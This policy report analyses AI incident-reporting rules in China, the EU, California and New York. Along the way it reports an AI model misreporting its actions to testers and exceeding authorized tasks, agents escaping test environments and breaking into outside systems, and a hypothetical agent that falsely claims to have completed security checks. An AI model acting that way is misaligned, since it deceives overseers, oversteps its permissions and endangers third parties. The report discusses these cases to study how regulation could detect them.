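# Whether China's content-security reporting rules can bring dangerous AI failures to light

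## What it means for a reporting rule to reveal an AI failure

An AI incident reporting rule requires a company to tell a public authority when its AI system has caused harm or behaved in a way the law treats as a warning sign. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to act on unlawful output and report it. The European Union, California and New York also have reporting rules, which focus mostly on physical and societal harm. All of these rules are new, and their drafters had different failures in mind.

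Suppose a chatbot on the Chinese market answers a question about Taiwan by praising the island's democratization. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to a Chinese standard for generative AI, that puts this subject under "undermining national unity." The answer injures nobody, but it breaks the content rules, and a reviewer can easily see that. Now suppose a model finishes a task for its developers and gives them a false account of how it did the work. The account is fluent and contains nothing unlawful. Something close to this happened at OpenAI, which in September 2026 shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what actions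 it had taken.

For anyone worried about AI catastrophes, the false account is the more serious of these failures, and it shows no obvious sign that anything is wrong. To reveal it, a reporting rule would have to bring it to the attention of an authority able to act on it. Publicity is a separate matter. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI talked about it, but a company can stop disclosing such failures if it has no duty to report them.

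### What incident reporting is for

Developers test their models before release, but can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use reveals others, through emergent behavior, attacks and unplanned uses. A report about such a failure can warn other companies whose systems may share the flaw. It can help contain the failure if it reaches someone who can have the system restricted or switched off while the damage is still small. It can also add to the cases from which engineers and regulators learn what tends to go wrong.

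These aims place different demands on a reporting rule. Containing a failure requires a fast report, even if it has little detail. Learning from failures requires many reports, with enough detail about the system's actions and permissions for investigators to trace causes. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are especially useful for learning. Government monitoring in other fields already produces reports of near misses, medical complications and equipment malfunctions, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to make people willing to file them. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. But more reports are not always better. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes ways to filter out floods of spurious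 reports among the tools and institutions that autonomous AI systems will need.

### Misalignment, dangerous capability and loss of control

Three kinds of failure matter here, and they leave different traces.

Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, for example by deceiving them or gaming a test. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, since it misreported its actions and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back with testers. A misaligned model's output can look perfectly good, because the problem is a mismatch between the output and what the model actually did or was supposed to do.

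A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not anyone has used it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives the discovery of novel pathogens as an example. In August 2026, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that preceded GPT-6.1 Astra and was also unreleased at the time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Because the concern arose from a test result and nothing had to break for it to matter, a rule that covers only "incidents" in the everyday sense would not require a report.

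Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits set for it and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped isolated testing environments and broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare health insurance system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In late September OpenAI was still investigating possible further cases, and an operator cannot promptly stop a break-in it does not yet know about.

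Many authors use "loss of control" more strictly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) share a definition that requires "no clear path to regaining control." But *Signals in the Noise* also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It cites a scale from the research organization Apollo Research that runs from "deviation," through severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, to a permanent and maximally severe loss. The broader sense is more useful for judging reporting rules, since an authority that first learns of a problem at the top of that scale has learned of it too late. But the broader sense needs a minimum threshold, because on the loosest reading a chatbot that gets past one of its own guardrails has escaped control, and few people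 would want a government to receive a report each time.

A system can fail in all of these ways or only some of them. A perfectly obedient model with strong hacking skills is still dangerous if a criminal uses it. A deceptive model may do little harm for now if its skills are weak.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese official texts use the word *anquan* (安全) for all of these failures and much else. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) explains that in English, safety concerns the prevention of harm in general, while security often implies an adversary. *Anquan* covers both. It can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, to the cybersecurity of a model, or to content security, the regulatory aim of keeping politically prohibited, illegal and otherwise harmful information out of what a service publishes or generates. Sheehan (2024), in *China's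 Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear, as does the translation newsletter ChinAI. Official translators have chosen one word or the other, sometimes using both in the same document. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* has "safety" in its title and "sustainable security" in its first principle.

China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, required providers to complete *anquan* evaluations. Their purpose, Sheehan writes, was to prevent the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. The term can make such rules sound like requirements to test for dangerous models. Under the 2025 standard that China Media Project examined, developers must guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", the first of which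 is violations of "core socialist values", and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update monthly.

Readers disagree about what *anquan* means in a voluntary AI pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw in the pledge a "strong similarity" to international thinking on catastrophic risk. China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had input into the 2025 standard and so probably understood the word in the standard's political sense. That warning is fair but goes a little too far. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) records that the signatories also promised red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and "alignment checks," and the checks are hard to explain as censorship alone.

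However, *anquan* does not always mean censorship. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." The clause appears in a passage on public security, after items on food and drug safety and on biosafety, and the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore reads it as a reference to large-scale threats to public safety rather than to content control, while noting that later official commentary gave mixed signals about which threats. A national emergency plan of February 2025 also listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the listing does not require any company to report anything.

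The word therefore settles very little, and one has to look at which events a text names and whether anyone must obey it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control appear in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. When the Framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, it means that such knowledge might spread to terrorists, which is a dangerous capability in the vocabulary above. The emphasis on content has lasted into 2026, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main annual AI conference, although Sheehan describes how regulators have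 since extended their tools to companion chatbots and, tentatively, to agents.

### The Chinese agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI, and most reports would naturally go to it. TC260, a technical committee under the CAC, writes national cybersecurity and AI security standards. CNCERT, the national network emergency team, is also under the CAC and published the AI Safety Governance Framework with TC260. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) documents that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signed the early rules on algorithms and synthetic media, which the CAC had drafted.

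### Four questions to put to any reporting rule

Whether a rule would surface a given failure depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the rule cover this actor at this stage of development?
2. Does the event meet the trigger, the legal description that starts the duty to report?
3. Would anyone notice the event?
4. Would the report reach someone able to act on it?

Coverage matters because many of the failures described above were found inside a laboratory. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behavior before any customer had the model. A reporting duty that applies only to services open to the public would not cover even an alarming finding of this kind.

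Whether an event counts as reportable depends on a definition's wording, which varies widely. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts cases of "near harm," whereas the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, requires that harm has occurred. Laws tend to be narrower than the archives. Sidhu and colleagues note that in California's statute, a clause on deception by the model determines whether an event that has not yet harmed anyone is reportable.

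A failure has to be detected before it can be reported. AI providers run automated classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for harmful or forbidden content. These are well suited to catching a banned political answer, because the offense is in the text, but a false account of completed work can be detected only by comparing it with a record of what the model did. Automated monitoring also misses more ordinary problems. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that humans, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. That figure is not a detection rate for deceptive models, which may well fool humans too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that the effects of agents' actions can also fall on outsiders and stay invisible to the companies that run and monitor the agents.

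The recipient of a report needs both legal power and technical skill to act on it, and governments do not always place both in the same agency. No single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, and China has a similar problem with a different structure. If a company's report about a model's deceptive behavior goes to someone trained to review political content, the company has met its obligation, but the authority may still not understand the failure.

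A rule can do well on three of these questions and still reveal nothing. For example, a company's AI agent might maintain software for hospitals in a country whose reporting law covers both the company and the agent. The law expressly requires reports of false statements by a model about its own actions, and the office that receives them employs good engineers and can order a shutdown. The agent skips a slow series of security checks and writes that it has completed them. The company's filters scan the message for harmful text and find none, and the engineer on duty reads the summary and moves on. Since nobody has noticed the failure, nobody reports it, and the office never learns that the hospitals are exposed.

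If the engineer catches the lie but the rule requires a report only after death or injury, the company can legally fix the fault without reporting it, and the authority still would not learn of it. A strong part of a reporting system does not make up for a weak one. If people noticed only one such lie in twenty, the authority would learn of only one in twenty, even if everything else worked perfectly.

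## What must be reported in China

China has no separate law on AI incidents, so the reporting duties of a company that runs a chatbot there are spread across several documents with different legal force. The most direct duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued these measures, which took effect on August 15, 2023.

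### Unlawful output and unlawful use

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory has no duty under these rules to report on an unreleased model. A developer that doesn't run its own chatbot can still be covered, because Article 22's definition of providers includes those who offer generative AI services through a programmable interface, which lets another company's software send requests to the model.

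Article 14 requires providers to report to "the relevant departments in charge" when they discover illegal content or a user doing something illegal with the service. If the problem is illegal content, the provider must also act against it, for example by stopping its generation and removing it, and correct the model, for instance through further training. If the problem is illegal use, the provider must also keep the records and respond with measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or ending the user's service.

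The article requires the provider to act "promptly" against illegal content but sets no deadline in hours or days for the report. It also sets no severity threshold, such as a minimum number of affected users or amount of damage. On a literal reading, a provider must report even one banned sentence shown to one user. The article does not specify what a report must contain or which department should receive it. Article 16 gives supervisory roles to the authorities for internet information, public security, industry, education and several other fields, so a provider has some choice, although the CAC is the obvious recipient.

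Article 14 depends on the provider discovering the problem, but the authorities can learn of it in other ways. Article 15 requires providers to run a channel for public complaints, Article 18 lets users complain directly to the authorities, and Article 19 lets inspectors require a provider to explain its training data, models and algorithms. These powers could matter a great deal when a company would rather not disclose a failure, but an inspector has to suspect something before asking about it.

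A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws don't cover the violation, Article 21 lets the authorities issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### What counts as unlawful or harmful

Article 4 of the Interim Measures lists prohibited content, beginning with incitement to subvert the state. A longer list appears in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out the 31 risks, the bank of test questions, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding risky material. Its appendices set minimum numbers of questions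 and keywords for particular categories, which give some idea of the drafters' priorities.

| Group of risks | Categories | Examples | Minimum test questions per category | Minimum keywords per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
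| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | None |

Political and otherwise illegal content makes up eight of the 31 categories, fewer than discrimination, but those eight account for at least 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has translated many of these documents. It concludes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that they reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. That is a reasonable reading, even if most of the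 categories concern something else. CSET also doubts how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

The 31 risks do not define "illegal content" in Article 14. A useless answer about a pension is a risk under the standard, but it is not a crime. The standard applies the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly to the first four groups, which contain 29 categories, and "unhealthy" clearly covers more than the law forbids. The first group comes closest to Article 14's "illegal content", since it largely repeats Article 4.

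The standard's pass mark also makes Article 14 hard to take literally. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers to the test questions must be free of all 31 risks, so a model can pass with one bad answer in ten. Users would see a lower rate, because the test questions are designed to provoke risky output and the 90% applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter has removed the worst of them. Even so, a popular service that fully meets the standard could produce unlawful answers every day. If the company reported each of them, the authority could easily miss a serious case among the routine ones. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard explains how a provider should distinguish serious cases from routine ones.

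What about an answer that is dangerous rather than offensive, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or a working piece of attack code? None of the 31 categories names weapons or attack code, but a few might cover them:

- "Endangering national security" could apply if the weapon or target were serious enough.
- "Promotion of terrorism or extremism" fits badly, because a dry set of instructions does not promote anything.
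- "Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" appears among violations of personal rights, and seems better suited to an answer that hurts a particular person.
- "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" is the most promising category, but it only helps if some other law bans the content.

An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), urged providers to pay attention to long-term risks. It called for caution toward AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for a focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard contain no such clause, although it was the passage most relevant to the failures this report considers. The omission probably makes little practical difference, since the 2024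 document did not connect the warning to any of its 31 risks or to a duty to report.

The standard helps with discovery. Providers must continuously monitor what users enter to prevent attacks on the model, such as data theft and injection attacks, which insert instructions to hijack it. They must also use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal and unhealthy input, and have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. This monitoring could still miss a user who asks for attack code, because the request is not an attack on the model and may not contain a listed keyword. When monitoring finds a safety issue, the provider must deal with it promptly and adjust the model, but the monitoring clauses do not mention telling the authorities.

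### The emergency response guide

TC260 has also written a guide for security emergencies in generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service* dates the consultation to December 2024 and the adoption to September 15, 2025. TC260 published the guide a week later. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, describes it in its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

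According to the newsletter, the guide covers three types of incident. Content security incidents involve harmful and illegal information. Data security incidents include leaks, tampering and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. Cyberattacks include denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic, and tampering with the model itself. The most important example for dangerous capabilities is a content security incident in which an AI shares "cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques." The 31 risks cover this kind of dangerous answer only by implication.

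MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories of incident, while the newsletter counts three. MLex's examples are content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. The two counts may be compatible. Concordia AI notes that the guide closely parallels China's general standards for cybersecurity incidents, and the general reporting form lists nine types, including malicious programs, equipment failures and rule-breaking operations, but none for content. The ten categories could be those nine plus content, and the newsletter's three could be the ones the guide develops for AI. This is a guess, but the three types appear in both accounts.

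The guide ranks incidents by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. There are four levels:

1. Especially major, such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
2. Major, such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
3. Significant.
4. General.

A provider should prepare by forming a response team, holding drills and keeping its test questions up to date. It should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as system traffic, in real time and with automated alerts. This is broader than the monitoring in the national standard. Monitoring the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, can show that somebody altered the model, but not that an unaltered model is lying. When an incident occurs, the provider should classify it, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the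 model, and notify regulators. Afterward it should audit the incident and share the lessons.

China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) records that the guide comes from TC260's secretariat and belongs to a series of "practical guidelines," which advise companies on good practice. A company would not break the law by ignoring the guide, though an official might well use it to judge whether the company had prepared properly. Concordia AI writes that the guide requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but "requires" is too strong if it suggests a legal duty.

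Observers also disagree about the guide's promise. The consultancy Trivium China titled its account *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) but acknowledged that the guide also deals with cyberattacks. Concordia AI finds only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse, but expects the procedures to build capacity that China could later apply to more extreme risks. Both descriptions seem fair. A team that has practiced shutting down a model can do so for any reason, but the guide gives it little help in recognizing loss of control because it never mentions the risk.

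### Cybersecurity incidents

The rules for attacks and breakdowns are much more precise. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. The regulator's explanation, which the news site Huanqiu published as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and that has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a hardware or software fault, force majeure or something else. An AI malfunction that damages a network could therefore qualify, but a near miss could not.

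"Network operators" must report incidents. The term covers the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide services through them, so a chatbot company has to report harm to its own systems. According to China Law Library's full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators' contracts with cybersecurity and maintenance contractors must require the contractors to tell them about incidents. Other organizations and individuals may report major incidents voluntarily.

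An operator must first grade the incident, and only the top three of four levels are reportable. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, sets out the criteria in *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026). An incident reaches the lowest reportable level, "relatively major," if it exposes the personal information of at least one million people or causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan. Theft or falsification of important data also qualifies if it poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability. These thresholds are high, and JETRO thinks incidents at the Japanese companies it advises are unlikely to meet them often.

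An incident also becomes reportable if attackers take over an organization's website or platform and spread illegal or harmful information that stays on the home page for 30 minutes or draws 10,000 views. Chinese regulators can evidently set numerical thresholds for content. But this one applies only after an attack or tampering, so it gives no guidance to a provider whose own model produced the material.

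The deadline depends on the operator and is counted from when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident. The authorities then have their own deadlines for passing reports up to the national level, as Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* explains.

| Operator | Recipient of the first report | Operator's deadline | Authority's deadline for passing on a more serious incident |
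|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The authority responsible for the sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central state bodies and their direct units | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| All others, including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

An operator that suspects a crime in connection with an incident must also promptly inform the police.

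If the operator does not yet understand the cause or likely course of the incident, its first report can cover just the affected system, the harm so far and the operator's response, with the rest sent later. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours for this supplement, while JETRO gives 72. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must submit a full analysis of causes, damage, responsibility and lessons. This sequence helps both to contain the incident and to learn from it, and Article 14 of the Interim Measures has nothing like it. The reports also go to a body with technical expertise, since the hotline, website and other channels that JETRO lists belong to CNCERT, the national emergency team.

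The measures mainly add detail to a reporting duty that already exists in laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). In the revised Cybersecurity Law, the duty is in Article 27. Breaching it carries a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan in ordinary cases, and 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or endangers cybersecurity, according to a police notice, *公安网安部门公布多起不履行数据安全保护义务案* (2026). JETRO puts the maximum for especially serious consequences at 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual. Operators face heavier penalties if they report late or falsely and this causes significant harm. They can receive lighter penalties, or none, if they took proper precautions and reported on time.

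The same notice describes a company in Quanzhou that had left a test server for its telephone system online without adequate protection. Attackers took over the server and used it to place calls. The police noticed the unusual traffic, penalized the company for failing to protect its network, and warned other operators to stop assuming that test environments carry no risk. Although the case did not involve AI or a failure to report, it shows that the Cybersecurity Law can apply to a system still in testing, whereas the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public.

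### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI. The revision took effect on January 1, 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data resources and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms for AI, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.

The article does not require companies to monitor their models or report anything. JETRO calls it a statement of principle that creates no direct legal duties for most companies. Concordia AI reaches the same conclusion and notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which deals with actions by the state. Regulators could still cite it later as the basis for more specific rules.

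### One answer with attack code

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot in China for a program that breaks into a common type of office server, and the chatbot supplies one that works. The next morning, an employee reviewing a sample of conversations finds the exchange. What does the company have to do?

The Interim Measures apply because the service is open to the public and the provider has discovered the answer. The company's lawyers must then decide whether the code is "illegal content." Article 4 does not mention attack code, so they would have to rely on its references to national security or harmful information, or find another law that prohibits supplying such code. A cautious company would probably report the answer, though a less cautious one could argue that the text is merely technical.

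Article 14 also covers illegal activity by users. If a company concludes that a user is breaking the law, it must restrict or cut off the account as appropriate, keep the records and report the activity. This can be hard to judge, because the company has seen a request and an answer but may know nothing about the user's purpose. Someone who asks for help attacking a server might be a criminal, or a security tester with permission to attack an employer's server.

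Article 14 does not specify how much the report must tell the authority. The company could satisfy the rule by truthfully writing that its chatbot produced a prohibited answer, that staff removed it and that engineers are retraining the model. That report would leave out whether the model can reliably write working attack code for anyone who asks, which is what a security specialist would most want to know.

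The national standard mostly affects what happens inside the company. Engineers would have to deal with the problem promptly and adjust the model, and they could add similar requests to the test questions. The emergency response guide fits the case much better, since it lists sharing hacking techniques as an example of a content security incident. But the guide's severity levels depend on the affected service, business losses and harm to society. One answer to one user hasn't interrupted anything or cost anyone money so far, so the company could reasonably put it at the lowest level. Even if the company chose a higher level, it would be notifying regulators on the basis of guidance rather than law.

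The cybersecurity incident measures do not yet apply, because no network has been harmed. If the user then runs the program against a hospital, shuts down its appointment system and causes losses of 6 million yuan, the losses exceed the reporting threshold. The hospital has four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office, or one hour to report to its sector authority and the police if the system is critical infrastructure. It must contact the police in any case, because the attack looks like a crime. The chatbot company has no duty under these measures, because its own systems are working normally.

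The hospital must report leads about possible attackers, how they got into the system and the vulnerabilities they exploited, but it has no obvious way of knowing that a chatbot wrote the program. The chatbot company may not know that anyone used the code. If it finds out, Article 14 clearly requires it to report on the user but sets no deadline. The authorities might then have one report about a damaged hospital and another about a chatbot's bad answer, possibly in different departments, and neither set of rules requires an official to compare them.

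## What must be reported in the EU, California and New York

The AI incident rules in the EU, California and New York cover deaths, injuries, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights, but not banned political content. In the two American states, they also cover a model deceiving its own developer. California and New York regulate only the developers of very large models, whereas the Chinese rules cover any generative AI service open to the public.

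### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The other applies to companies that provide AI systems for uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring. Both depend on the term "serious incident," which Article 3(49) defines. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

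- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly wide. If a chatbot explains how to sabotage a water plant and a user follows the instructions, the chatbot's answer has indirectly led to the damage. But a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair the next day might not count unless it also killed someone or did serious damage.

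Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay." The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

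The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signing the Code is voluntary. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers can use it to show compliance with the Act, while those that haven't signed must do so in some other way. Under the Code, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have their own deadlines. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to advise against making it.

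The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach seems to go further than the Act, because a breach is not among the results listed in Article 3(49). Stealing a copy of a dangerous model does not in itself kill anyone or damage anything, except perhaps the developer's own property. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report the theft until the thief uses the model to do harm.

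Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale in a country. Sidhu and colleagues give deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. In 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce any reports before the end of 2027.

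### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer can therefore be required to report an incident before it has released anything, and its report must state whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

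Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents," of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in a way that meets certain conditions.

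The law does not define loss of control but is much more specific about deception. It covers deception only when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The deception must also happen outside any test meant to provoke it, and it must point to "materially increased catastrophic risk."

The condition about catastrophic risk is demanding. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

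- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that lies about having run a routine software test would probably fall well short of these criteria, while one that disables its own monitoring to copy its weights to an outside server would come much closer to meeting them.

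A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and the law does not specify whether a developer that has alerted the police must also report to the Office of Emergency Services. If it does not have to, the office could miss the most urgent cases.

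SB 53 requires only a short report with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and the statement about internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Unlike China's cybersecurity measures, SB 53 does not require a full analysis afterward. The fifteen-day deadline is long if the aim is to contain a failure, and other developers will not learn much from a short description.

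The office must review every report from a developer. The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But SB 53 does not give the office power to make a developer restrict or switch off a model.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, but it sets penalties only for large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any large developer's revenue for that year.

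Federal duties could eventually replace these. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state AI laws would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to report under it. The state enacted a first version in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original article.

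The original version of New York's reporting rule was broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to report "safety incidents," which included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or unauthorized access to a model's weights. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but an incident was reportable even if no such harm had occurred. The final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident instead. A theft of weights, which could have been reportable under the original because of what the thief might do with them, is now reportable only if it results in death or injury.

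New York kept a shorter deadline than California. According to the text from the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. This makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the company knew. For an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, New York has the same 24-hour rule as California.

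Reports will go to a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the required contents, which are the same as California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large frontier developers.

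The new office can also make rules. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident. The office might use this power to request near-miss reports. A developer could object that a regulator should not undo the legislature's recent decision to replace a broad definition with a narrow one, and it is unclear who would win.

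### Whether harm has to happen first

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that most reporting triggers in the EU and California require harm to have happened already. The wording of the laws supports them. Of the four results in the EU's definition and the four kinds of incident in California's, six require death, injury, damage or a serious disruption. The exceptions are breaches of fundamental rights in the EU's definition, which can happen without physical harm, and deception in California's. New York's law will also cover deception because it copied California's definition.

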